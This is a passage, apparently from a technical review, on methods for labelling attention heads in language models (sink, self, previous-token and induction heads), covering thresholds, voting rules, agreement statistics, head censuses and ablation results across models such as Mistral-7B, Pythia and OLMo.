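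Gu and colleagues found that the metric tends to fall as texts get longer, especially with a strict threshold. One likely reason is dilution, as with the earlier example of a broad head. Suppose a head always gives the first token 20 times as much weight as each other visible token. At query position i, the first token's share is 20/(20 + i), and the average over the column is:

| Tokens in the text | Average attention to the first token |
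| --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.45 |
| 128 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 0.21 |
| 1,024 | 0.08 |

The head behaves the same way throughout, but it stops counting as a sink head somewhere between 128 and 256 tokens. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ε. They picked 0.3 because it was fairly strict without being very sensitive to length, and they recommend keeping T fixed in any comparison.

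The kind of text matters too. This table gives the share of heads that passed on ordinary text, on random tokens, and on one random token repeated 64 times:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The zeros occur because attention spreads over the identical tokens. Without a separate position vector, these tokens have identical vectors in every layer, so they all develop the large activations of a sink. GPT-2 XL's learned position vectors still distinguish the first token.

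The subject of ordinary text made almost no difference across the 17 domains that Gu and colleagues tried. Random tokens are riskier because we can't safely assume that they bias the results in a known direction. They lowered the share of sink heads in all four models here, but Xu found far more first-token heads on random tokens than on natural text in Pythia 160M. Xu used a different model and a different rule, so it's hard to say which of them reversed the effect.

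### Voting

A vote labels each row, then counts the labels. Voita and colleagues use a strict version, in which one relative position must receive the largest weight at least 90% of the time. A vote doesn't account for the size of the winning weight, so a head could pass with 5% of its attention on the target in every row. Voita and colleagues also measured the average of each row's largest weight, leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol. It was above 0.8 for every positional head they found, so in their models the largest weight was usually well ahead of the rest.

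*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) similarly counts how often a head's largest weight falls on a neighbouring token, with looser cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.7. If that count combines the tokens before and after, a head could reach 0.8 by alternating between them, so a high value wouldn't show that it is a previous-token head.

Mudarisov and colleagues use a plurality vote, in which the most common label wins even without a majority. Their procedure has four steps:

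1. Label every row except query position 0 by its largest value-weighted attention, as "Diagonal" (the current token), "Sink" (the first token) or "Other".
2. Within each text, give the head its most common row label.
3. Across texts, give the head its most common text label.
4. Call the head a Retriever if the winner is Diagonal, a Mixer if it is Sink and a Reset head if it is Other.

A tie in either vote counts as Other. Every text starts with a BOS token, which avoids random tokens at position 0, and continues with a passage from a single document.

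The procedure has no threshold to tune, so it gives almost every head a definite label, even when the vote is close. With three classes, a label can win with just over a third of the rows. Voting in two stages can also overturn a clear majority of rows. Suppose a head has three texts of 100 rows each. Diagonal beats Other by 51 to 49 in two of them and loses by 10 to 90 in the third. Other has 188 of the 300 rows, but Diagonal wins two texts to one, so the head becomes a Retriever. However, two-stage voting also prevents one very long or unusual text from deciding the result.

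Mudarisov and colleagues ran the vote on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each cell gives the share on OpenWebText and then on WikiText:

| Model | Heads | Retriever (self) | Mixer (first token) | Reset (other) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 6.5%, 7.3% | 19.9%, 23.9% | 73.5%, 68.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 11.1%, 10.7% | 60.0%, 60.7% | 28.9%, 28.5% |
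| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 6.0%, 5.8% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 52.9%, 53.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 144 | 14.6%, 15.3% | 35.4%, 31.9% | 50.0%, 52.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 448 | 17.2%, 17.0% | 50.7%, 51.1% | 32.1%, 31.9% |

Self heads are a minority in every model, and the largest class depends on the model. The largest difference between the two collections is 4.8 percentage points, for Reset heads in Llama-2-7B.

Mudarisov and colleagues conclude that the labels are stable across the two collections, but similar totals for each label don't show that each head kept its label. In Mistral-7B, the counts were 61, 421 and 542 on OpenWebText and 59, 421 and 544 on WikiText. Between two and 962 of the 1,024 heads could have changed label, though the upper figure would require nearly all the Reset heads to swap places with the others. The true number is probably much closer to two, but only a head-by-head comparison could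 confirm that.

There is some evidence that the labels voted on across all query positions also hold at the last position, not just on average. Most of the paper's other measurements use only that position. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest contributions to a Retriever head's output at the last position were, on average, much better aligned with the current token's value vector than with the first token's. This supports the label for Retriever heads as a group, though an individual head could still be an exception.

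### Unanimity and two difficult heads

The strictest rule requires the same label in every row, as in Xu's five-position check, where 79% of self heads and 78% of previous-token heads passed. A head that gets its usual label 95% of the time, independently in each row, passes with probability 0.95ⁿ for n rows. That is 77% for five rows, 36% for 20 and 0.6% for 100. With 100 rows, the same head would pass the 90% rule about 99% of the time. Unanimity rates are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same number of rows.

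Consider a head with these weights at five positions:

| Target | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current token | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Previous token | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Four of the five rows are labelled "self", which also has the higher average, but the third row is not. I would give that disagreement more weight than the majority label, because the head gives each of the two tokens about two-fifths of its attention in every row, and "self" describes only one of them.

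Suppose a head gives all of its attention to the previous token in half of its rows and all of it to the first token in the rest. Its average attention weights are 0.5 for each token, the same as for a head that splits its attention evenly between the two in every row. The average of each row's largest weight distinguishes them, since it is 1.0 for the head that switches and 0.5 for the one that splits.

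The next table compares the rules on these heads, with the even split changed slightly to avoid a tie:

| Head | Averages | Vote | 90% rule | Unanimity | Average largest weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near tie between self and previous-token | 0.43 and 0.39 | Self | Fails | Fails | 0.44 |
| Switches between previous-token and first-token | 0.50 and 0.50 | Tie | Fails | Fails | 1.00 |
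| Gives 0.51 to the previous token and 0.49 to the first in every row | 0.51 and 0.49 | Previous-token | Passes | Passes | 0.51 |

The head with the steady split passes even the strictest test, although its label leaves out nearly half of its attention. Because a consistent label can be incomplete, the average weights are worth reporting too.

### Significance tests for head roles

Statistical tests for head labels are older than the current debate about query positions. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) objected that studies of BERT relied on averages that a few unusual inputs could inflate. They score a head on a role by dividing its average attention to the role's target tokens by its average attention to all tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. If there is only one target token and it receives a share a of the attention over T tokens,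 the score is a · T.

They compute this for 1,000 inputs and test whether the true average is above 3:

z = (average score − 3) / (s/√1000)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores across inputs. The head gets the role if z is above about 1.64, which corresponds to a 5% significance level. Each role has its own test, so a head can have several roles or none. Pande and colleagues chose 3 because it was the first whole number above the average of all their scores (about 2.8).

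The results were clear-cut, with only 1.8% of p-values between 0.05 and 0.95. This is partly because 1,000 inputs make the average very precise. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4, the average only has to be above 3.21 to pass. The test therefore differs from a plain cut-off at 3 only for heads whose average is close to 3. Pande and colleagues show one such head, with an average above 3 but not significantly so.

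The test also doesn't fully solve the problem of unusual inputs. Suppose a head scores 40 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Its average is 4, its standard deviation is 12 and z is about 2.6, so it gets the role despite never attending to the target in 90% of inputs. The test checks whether the average is high, but a structural label should apply only if the pattern is common. Testing the share of rows or texts with the label would address that. The threshold is also low for a single target, since a score of 3 in a text of 100 tokens requires only 3% of the attention.

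Any such test should treat texts, not rows, as the independent units, because 250 rows from one text contain much less information than one row from each of 250 texts.

### Agreement beyond chance

When one label is very common, rows can agree often by chance, so their agreement is weak evidence about individual heads. If 80% of all labels are first-token, two labels drawn at random are both first-token 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. They can also match on one of the other labels, so chance agreement is between 64% and 68%.

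Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Suppose each head gets a label at n positions, and n(c) of those labels are c. The share of pairs of positions that agree for that head is:

agreement = [sum of n(c)² over the labels − n] / [n(n − 1)]

A head with four self labels and one previous-token label has an agreement of (16 + 1 − 5)/20 = 0.6, because six of its ten pairs match. If P is the average over heads and p(c) is the overall share of label c, then:

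chance agreement E = sum of p(c)² over the labels

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the observed agreement P is 0.90, κ is 0.85 for three equally common labels but only 0.69 for two labels split 80:20.

For the 23 heads in Xu's check, κ would be about 0.73 to 0.83 if every disagreement was between self and previous-token. That is well above chance, though the exact value depends on labels Xu didn't publish.

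The same calculation works for two text collections instead of several positions. If labels were assigned at random in Mistral-7B's class proportions, about 45% of heads would get the same label in both collections, and the class shares would still look almost identical. Head-by-head agreement would need to be well above 45% to show that the labels are consistent.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every head has the same label. If 95% of labels are first-token, 5% are self and 92% of pairs agree, κ is only about 0.16. The low value correctly reflects that the agreement gives little evidence about which heads are the exceptions, but it doesn't mean the first-token labels are wrong. Reporting agreement separately for each label helps avoid this confusion.

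### A procedure for labelling heads

There is no standard procedure, but the following one would catch most of the problems above. The cut-offs are judgement calls, so anyone using it should check whether different cut-offs change the conclusions.

1. **Choose the texts.** Use a few hundred passages of ordinary text, each from a single document and all the same length, such as 256 tokens. Start each one with a BOS token if the model normally expects it. Run random tokens as a separate test and don't pool the results. If a head's share of self rows varies between texts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 200 texts pin down its average to within about 1.4 points.

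2. **Choose the rows.** Leave out positions 0 and 1, where the targets coincide, and use all the others. Group them into bands, such as 2–15, 16–63 and 64–255. The last band has 192 of the 254 rows, so a pooled result could easily hide a different pattern near the start. Within each band, separate tokens that are new to the text from tokens that have occurred before. L0H5 would look like a self head in one group and not in the other.

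3. **Label each row.** Find the visible token with the largest weight and label the row self, previous-token, first-token or other. If the question is which token contributes most to the head's output, repeat this with value-weighted attention and report both results.

4. **Combine the rows.** For each group, compute the share of rows with each label in every text, then average over texts. Also compute the average weight on each target and the average largest weight. To get a confidence interval, resample whole texts and repeat the calculation.

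5. **Assign a label or return "unstable".** Give the head a label if that label wins at least 90% of rows in every group. Otherwise, return "unstable". If a confidence interval includes 90%, add more texts before deciding, because a small sample isn't evidence that the head changes its behaviour.

An "unstable" result is more informative with a reason. If two targets have similar average weights and the largest weight at each position is low on average, the head is probably close to a tie. If the largest weight is high on average but the target that receives it changes, the head switches between targets, and comparing new and repeated tokens may show when. If the top target changes from one band of query positions to the next, the cause may be distance or the length of the visible text. A head that consistently attends to something outside the three classes should be labelled "other" rather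 than "unstable", since its behaviour may be stable.

A study should report the average weights even for heads that pass. "Previous-token in 97% of rows, with 0.51 of the attention there and 0.45 on the first token" is much more useful than "previous-token". For the model as a whole, the study should report the text length, the number of texts and rows, the rule for ties, kappa, and the agreement for each label. It should also include the unstable heads in the total, because leaving them out would make the remaining labels look more reliable and the three classes look more common than they are.

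## How common each label is, and how many heads fit only one

There seems to be no published count of every class across all the heads of a model. The closest is a table in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, where Xu labelled the heads with the most varied output in three models:

| Label | Karpathy 124M, top 30 | Pythia 160M, top 30 | Pythia 410M, top 30 | Pythia 410M, top 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
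| Self | 14 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Previous-token | 9 | 9 | 14 | 25 |
| First-token | 0 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

The last column adds up to only 79. Xu counts 65 labelled heads in that group, one more than the table lists, so the missing head probably has a label that the table leaves out, such as local or duplicate-token.

Among the top-ranked heads, self heads are the largest group in the two smaller models, and previous-token heads are the largest in Pythia 410M. First-token heads are rare there, mostly because the ranking favours heads whose output varies. Karpathy 124M has 29 first-token heads, all outside the top 30. For Pythia 410M, Xu puts the share of first-token heads across the whole model at 70% or more, which is at least 269 of its 384 heads. Only 20 of those are in the top 80, so first-token heads make up at least 82% of the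 other 304.

Xu also concludes from these counts that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the size of the model. This range follows almost entirely from where Xu cut off the lists of heads. The lists cover the top 30 of 144 heads and the top 80 of 384, both 20.8% of the total, so the result couldn't have been higher than that, and most of the listed heads got a label. Adding the first-token heads outside the lists raises the labelled share to at least 40% in Karpathy 124M and 82% in Pythia 410M.

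Xu also counted heads that attend to the induction target more than they would to a random one, and got similar figures, 18.1% for Pythia 160M and 18.5% for Pythia 410M. A head needs a selectivity of only about 2× to be counted. The same count gave 4.7%, 25.8% and 27.3% in three larger models, and Xu accepts that the constant share doesn't extend to them.

### First-token heads in larger models

In those three models, which have about a billion active parameters each, first-token heads outnumber all the others combined. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it runs only some of its feed-forward networks for each token.

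| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads in the model | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| First-token share in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* | 54% | 78% | Not given |
| First-token share in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| Previous-token heads (at least 100×) | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Induction heads (at least 50×) | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last two rows use stricter thresholds than the 30× used for the first-token shares, so the other classes look somewhat rarer than they are.

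The two papers' first-token shares differ slightly, by about five heads in Pythia 1B and seven in OLMo 1B, which is too little to change the overall picture. Both papers describe the same 2,000 random texts and the same 30× threshold, so neither of those explains the difference. Xu doesn't comment on it, and another passage in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* gives a range of 52% to 81% across the three models, whose lower end matches neither set of shares. A few heads near the threshold could change class if the code computed the baseline slightly differently or used a different numerical precision.

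Model size doesn't explain the differences between models very well. On random texts, the first-token share in the Pythia family rises from 43% at 160 million parameters to at least 70% at 410 million, then falls to between 54% and 58% at a billion. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) identifies head width (the number of entries in a head's query and key vectors) as the main architectural cause of sinks. With the total width of all heads held constant, fewer and wider heads gave stronger sinks and better predictions. But Pythia 1B has heads four times as wide as Pythia 410M's and a smaller first-token share, so width can't be the whole explanation either.

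### How the first-token share grew

Xu applied the same labels to checkpoints from throughout training:

| Model | First-token share by number of training tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 11% at 6 billion, 30% at 21 billion, 46% at 80 billion, 58% at 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 0% at 52 billion, 7% at 117 billion, 70% at 264 billion, 81% at 1,350 billion and at 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE | 4% at 20 billion, 42% at 104 billion, 51% at 419 billion, 70% at 838 billion, 76% at 5,117 billion |

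OLMo 1B stands out because most of its first-token heads appeared between two consecutive sampled checkpoints. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but the checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so the change could have been fairly gradual between them. OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on the same collection of text, so the difference between them suggests that architecture affects how the share of first-token heads grows. With only one training run per model, chance could also account for some of the difference.

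First-token heads began to increase in the middle of each network. In Pythia 1B, the earliest were in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14, and layers 0 to 3 never gained any. In OLMoE, layer 2 had none until about 2,500 billion tokens into training, over 100 times as many as the middle layers needed. By the end of training, all 16 heads in layers 3 and 4 of OLMo 1B were first-token heads, compared with only seven in its last layer.

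Xu reports that no head stopped being a first-token head after becoming one. But Xu also dates the first such head in OLMo 1B to 10 billion tokens and reports a share of zero at 23 billion and 52 billion, so either that head lost the label or one of the figures is wrong.

Layers 0 and 1 had no first-token heads at any checkpoint in any of the three models. Xu describes this as an architectural property that training never changes. I suspect it depends partly on the test texts, which begin with an ordinary random token. In layer 0 of a model with rotary encoding, a key depends only on its token and its distance from the query, so a head can't distinguish position 0 from other positions unless a special token marks it. In layer 1, the first token may not yet have the very large entries that make it easy to find.

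Early layers can detect a BOS token. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B uses it in the first layer, and the sinks in the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B also depended on it. Xu's result is therefore good evidence about texts without a BOS token, but it probably wouldn't hold for every model that uses one.

The first-token share also stayed the same when Karpathy 124M, already trained on FineWeb, trained on OpenWebText for another 8,000 steps. Xu measured 20.1%, or 29 heads, before and after. For induction, Xu also checked the individual heads, and the same five passed the 50× threshold both times. This is a fairly easy test because both collections are English web text and the extra training was short. A switch to computer code would be much more informative.

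### A census of Mistral-7B

For all counts, Xu labels each head by its best class, however much of its attention goes elsewhere. Oskin (2026) measured how much goes elsewhere in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. Oskin cut four novels into 100 windows of 2,048 tokens and recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B at 102,400 query positions.

Oskin first set aside attention to sinks, which made up 60% of the total, then sorted the rest into categories by how the attended token relates to the query. Oskin counts 12 of these categories as operations, although the published table splits them into 13 rows. Attention to distant function tokens, such as commas and articles, doesn't count as an operation.

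| Attended token | Share of non-sink attention | Heads with this as their best operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current token | 7.2% | 69 |
| The previous token | 8.1% | 214 |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% | – |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% | – |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% | 208 |
| Content tokens at least 65 back | 18.4% | 490 |
| Induction, copying and text structure | 11.7% | – |
| Function tokens at least 65 back | 17.3% | Not an operation |

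The rows with a dash together account for the remaining 43 heads. The count of 69 self heads is close to the 59 to 61 that Mudarisov and colleagues found in the same model by voting.

For the median head, the best operation received only 23% of the non-sink attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. For the 214 heads labelled previous-token, the label means only that no other operation received more of the head's attention.

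The count of 490 heads that favour distant content also calls for some caution, because that category can cover almost 2,000 positions, while the previous-token category always covers one. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text would score well in the distant category without favouring any particular content. Oskin notes that this category and the sink share both depend on window length.

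### Why the census finds so few pure heads

Two choices affect the result a lot: leaving out the sinks and dividing nearby tokens into several categories. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to sinks and divides the rest like this:

| Attended token | Share of all attention | Share of non-sink attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current token | 6% | 15% |
| The previous token | 9% | 22.5% |
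| 2 to 8 tokens back | 12% | 30% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 5% | 12.5% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 4% | 10% |
| At least 65 tokens back | 4% | 10% |

If sinks count as a target, this head is a sink head with a clear majority. Without them, its largest category is "2 to 8 tokens back", at 30%. If each of those seven tokens has its own category, the head becomes a previous-token head at 22.5%, very close to the median in the census. If everything within 64 tokens counts as one local category, the head is 90% local.

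Oskin may have scored the seven tokens separately when ranking operations. The description refers to "each of the tokens two to eight back", and separate scoring would explain why a band with 18.1% of the attention is the best operation for so few heads. If so, treating the band as one operation would probably move many heads out of the previous-token group.

Merging categories also made a big difference in the real data. When Oskin combined the operations into four families, 191 heads (19%) were nearly pure local heads. Another 159 mixed two families, and 674 combined local attention with attention to distant content and function words. Most heads still weren't pure, but "local" described far more of them well than "previous-token" or "self" did.

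Excluding sinks makes each remaining operation look larger, because its share is calculated from non-sink attention only. An operation with 23% of the non-sink attention gets only about 9% of all attention in a head with the average sink share. But the exclusion also rules out the first-token label, the only one that could have made many heads look pure.

The median head gave the sinks at least 90% of its attention at only 3.8% of query positions. A quarter of the heads did so at 22.6% of positions or more. So a 60% average mostly reflects heads that give the sinks much of their attention while still attending to other tokens.

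Oskin also defines a sink broadly, counting the BOS token, the first 64 positions, every newline and any other token that takes more than 5% of a window's attention. If the queries were spread evenly over the window, a head with completely uniform attention would put about 14% of it on the first 64 positions alone, and all of that would count as sink attention. A narrower definition would lower the 60%, though probably not by enough to change the general result.

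However, a definition that covers only the first token would miss some real sinks. In layer 2, the first newline's vector was 712 times as long as a typical token's, and the BOS token's was 614 times as long. Later newlines were ordinary. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* acknowledges a similar problem with its own measure of head activity, which uses only the first token in ordinary models.

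The diffuse heads in the census could still get a label from Xu's method, because a head can strongly prefer a token and still give it only a small share of its attention. For example, a head that gives 9.2% of its attention to the previous token in a 2,048-token window has a previous-token selectivity of about 207× with the measured baseline, almost seven times the threshold.

In Mistral, the two induction categories received only 3.4% of non-sink attention, but 107 heads gave a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one at least three times as much attention as they usually gave at that distance. L18H0, an extreme case, gave such tokens 51% of its non-sink attention, while L20H20 gave them only 3%. L18H0's preference was much stronger when the previous word matched as well. Both heads respond to repeats, but "induction head" describes much more of L18H0's behaviour.

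### Heads with several behaviours

Oskin's averages leave open whether a head splits its attention at every token or switches between targets. Studies of individual heads offer some clues.

L11H14 in Pythia 410M scored 287× for first-token and 124× for induction, which correspond to about 53% and 33% of its attention at the last position. These are averages over 2,000 texts, so the head could split its attention this way in every text, or it could attend mainly to the induction target in some texts and to the first token in others. Xu says that heads with more than one sizeable selectivity are common in larger models.

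*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one newline to a previous one. On a broad range of text, the same head also links the two parts of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776", and the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

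To check whether the three behaviours were separate, Luger and colleagues looked at the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest effects. All three sets of vectors formed distinct clusters that matched the behaviours. Few of the examples they looked at fell outside the three groups, and they are fairly confident that the head does several unrelated things.

A previous-token label would combine two of these behaviours, which are separate inside the head, and miss the third. In years and split words, the head attends to the previous token, so both would count as previous-token behaviour. At a newline, the target is usually many tokens back, so the row would count as "other". The label would also hide how narrow the behaviours are. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in two, but the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

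Another head in the same model looks more like a single type. Researchers first knew it for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but it also appears in sentiment classification and dialogue. In each case, it finds and copies content that the model has marked as relevant. Its vectors formed one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has a single purpose. Even if it does, the head would be hard to describe with any positional label, because the relevant content can be anywhere.

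### Active and dormant heads

Some heads have a single function that is needed only occasionally. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, using a one-layer model with a single head. They trained it on character sequences in which each character usually determined the probabilities for the next. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger.

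The trained head attended to the previous character at those three triggers, where Guo and colleagues call it active, and to the BOS token at the other 61 characters, where they call it dormant. When they removed the head's output, the model could no longer copy, but its other predictions were unaffected. The head has one function, but a label based on a single position would be previous-token or first-token depending on the character there.

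Guo and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Llama-2-7B. L16H25 mostly attended to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made predictions clearly worse on code and hardly changed them on Wikipedia. Labelling this head using only Wikipedia would give a very consistent first-token label but miss the head's role in predicting code. They saw context-dependent behaviour in many other heads, but chose this one because the condition that changes its behaviour was easy to interpret.

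Some of the heads in Xu's first-token counts (54% to 81%) could be dormant on the test texts and active elsewhere, since random tokens contain no code for a code head to respond to. Induction heads, similarly, attend to the first token when there is no repeat. The counts measure how many heads default to the first token under those conditions, and the number with no other function could be much smaller.

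### Clustering the patterns of each head

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) grouped attention tables by their appearance instead of choosing labels in advance. They used three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, and collected about 110,000 tables per head from 11 tasks, ten involving Java code and one using random tokens. They compressed each table into a short vector with a neural network designed for images, then clustered the vectors separately for each head.

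Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model produced only a few clusters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, some heads produced many, especially in later layers. Fewer heads did so in the 15-billion-parameter model, so variety doesn't always increase with model size.

The number of clusters a head has isn't the number of labels it needs, though a few clusters per head would fit the idea that heads have a small number of typical patterns. Two tables can both have a strong previous-token diagonal and land in different clusters because of fainter stripes elsewhere. Katzy and colleagues took the logarithm of the attention weights before compressing them, which makes those faint parts more prominent. The random-token task could add a cluster that never appears in real code. Conversely, a head that always splits its attention between two tokens could form a single cluster. Katzy and colleagues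 didn't measure how often the dominant target changes between clusters of the same head, which would be useful to know.

### Types of head or summaries of a mixture

Calling something a previous-token head could mean that attending to the previous token is its role in the model, or only that this is the largest of several things it does. The evidence for the first reading is mostly that heads behave consistently. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored how well heads in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters recall distant tokens, and found that each head's score was very similar from one document to the next. The paper concludes that a single long text is enough to divide the heads into retrieval heads and local heads. Most of the self and previous-token heads in Xu's five-position check also kept their labels.

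A head that mixes operations can still get the same label in every document, for example if it always gives the previous token 23% of its non-sink attention and never gives any other operation more. The Qwen3 result is therefore compatible with Oskin's census, particularly since dividing heads into retrieval and local is much coarser than separating self from previous-token.

Treating the label as a head's type works well for the strongest heads. L6H9 in Karpathy 124M gives the previous token about 99% of its attention at the position Xu measured, so there is little else to describe there. Treating labels as types also works reasonably well for broad families, such as the 191 nearly pure local heads in Mistral. For most of Mistral's other heads, I think "previous-token" or "self" is better read as a summary that leaves out more than it includes.

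Heads like L16H25 and the one in Claude Haiku 3.5 don't fit either reading very well. Averaging would make L16H25 look like partly a first-token head, to a degree that depends on how much code the sample contains. A conditional description, such as "attends to the first token except in code", is more accurate and still applies when the amount of code changes.

We don't know how many of Oskin's 1,005 diffuse heads are like this. The average largest weight per row, calculated without the sinks, would help us find out. A set of conditions could describe the heads that switch between targets, but not those that spread their attention at every token.

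## What a label predicts when the head is removed

A head could attend to the previous token at every query position of every text, and the model might still do just as well without it. Researchers check this by ablation, removing the head's output and measuring how much worse the model gets. Zero-ablation sets the output to zero. Mean-ablation replaces it with the head's average output over the test texts, so the model loses only the part that varies from text to text. The choice matters most for a head that writes nearly the same vector everywhere, because mean-ablation barely changes such a head's output.

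Removing any group of heads can hurt a model, so a useful experiment compares the effect of removing the labelled heads with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The label is informative only if the two effects clearly differ.

### Previous-token heads and induction

Induction heads use information that previous-token heads supply, so removing the previous-token heads should break induction. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu zeroed every head whose best class was previous-token and whose selectivity was at least 100×. The table gives the share of the 2,000 random-token texts in which the model predicted B after the second A.

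| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Removing the previous-token heads reduced accuracy to zero or close to it in all three models, as expected, but the baselines were already very low. OLMo 1B's baseline of 1% is far above the roughly 0.01% expected from random guessing among the 9,900 possible tokens, but it amounts to only 20 correct texts. In OLMoE, removing random heads also lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the previous-token heads.

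The controls may also be too lenient. Xu gives identical control figures for a separate experiment that removed only three or four induction heads per model, and probably reused the figures. If so, the controls involved fewer heads, mostly from other layers. That matters because several of OLMo 1B's previous-token heads are in layers 0 and 1, and a later experiment showed that removing five random heads from layer 0 can ruin that model's performance.

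Each control was also a single random draw. In an appendix, Xu repeated the control for a larger set of induction heads (those with a selectivity of at least 10×) to see how much the results vary. In Pythia 1B, the original draw had raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, averaging 8.02%. Xu couldn't find out why removing random heads sometimes raises accuracy so much. The extra draws ranged from 0.75% to 1.95% in OLMo 1B and from 3.85% to 15.60% in OLMoE. There is no such check for the previous-token control, so we don't know how much it varies.

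General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result, at least in Pythia 1B. When Xu later mean-ablated that model's previous-token heads, accuracy on a task about dates didn't change.

Removing a single previous-token head can have little effect even when removing the whole group matters. In Karpathy 124M, removing L1H9, L1H11 or L6H10 alone reduced the 16.1% baseline by at most 1 percentage point, whereas removing any one of three induction heads reduced it by 5 to 10 points. Other previous-token heads may make up for the missing one, or induction may depend mainly on a different one, such as L6H9, which is much more selective.

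### Previous-token heads on other tasks

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu moved on to four tasks that probably take several steps:

- **Indirect object:** completing a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something.
- **Greater-than:** completing the end year of an event so that it falls after the start year.
- **Successor:** continuing a sequence of days, months or numbers.
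- **Variable binding:** naming the city where one of two people lives, after a sentence about each.

The next table gives each model's accuracy and the change, in percentage points, after mean-ablating its previous-token heads. A dash marks a result that Xu gives only in a chart.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 90.4%, −82 | 87.8%, +6 | 58.6%, +26 |
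| Greater-than | 99.6%, 0 | 99.6%, −0.2 | 99.6%, −6 |
| Successor | 78.8%, −28 | 80.5%, – | 76.3%, −58 |
| Variable binding | 49.0%, −6 | 79.0%, −32 | 91.0%, −38 |

The effect of removing heads with the same label ranges from a loss of 82 points to a gain of 26. OLMoE's mistakes on the indirect-object task were mostly words that weren't names, so the gain may have come from removing heads that made it less likely to answer with a name.

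On the indirect-object task, a different attention pattern mattered most in each model. In Pythia 1B, it was attention to the previous token. In OLMo 1B, it was attention from the end of the sentence to the giver. Removing the top five heads with this pattern lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with an average of 6.6 points over ten random draws (standard deviation 9.3). In OLMoE, it was attention to the recipient, and removing those heads lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random draws. Pythia 1B also has heads that attend strongly to the recipient, which is the right answer, but removing them raised accuracy by 7 points, so they don't play the role their pattern suggests.

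These comparisons also show why it helps to use several control draws. A single draw for OLMo 1B suggested that removing random heads helped by 5 points, which made the effect of the selected heads look even more specific than it was. The published ten-draw controls don't cover the previous-token heads, so the figures in the table above are less reliable.

Xu slightly overstates the differences in concluding that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same main pattern with a similar effect. Removing previous-token heads caused the largest loss on variable binding in both OLMo 1B and OLMoE, at 32 and 38 points. Xu's suggestion that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks is based on only three tasks in one model. On greater-than, the loss from removing those heads was only 1.4 points (seven of the 500 prompts) larger than the loss from removing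 the task's own heads.

### First-token heads that a model can do without

If a first-token head is inactive, removing it should have little effect. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they scored every head, zeroed those with scores beyond a cut-off and recorded the model's answer. They looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

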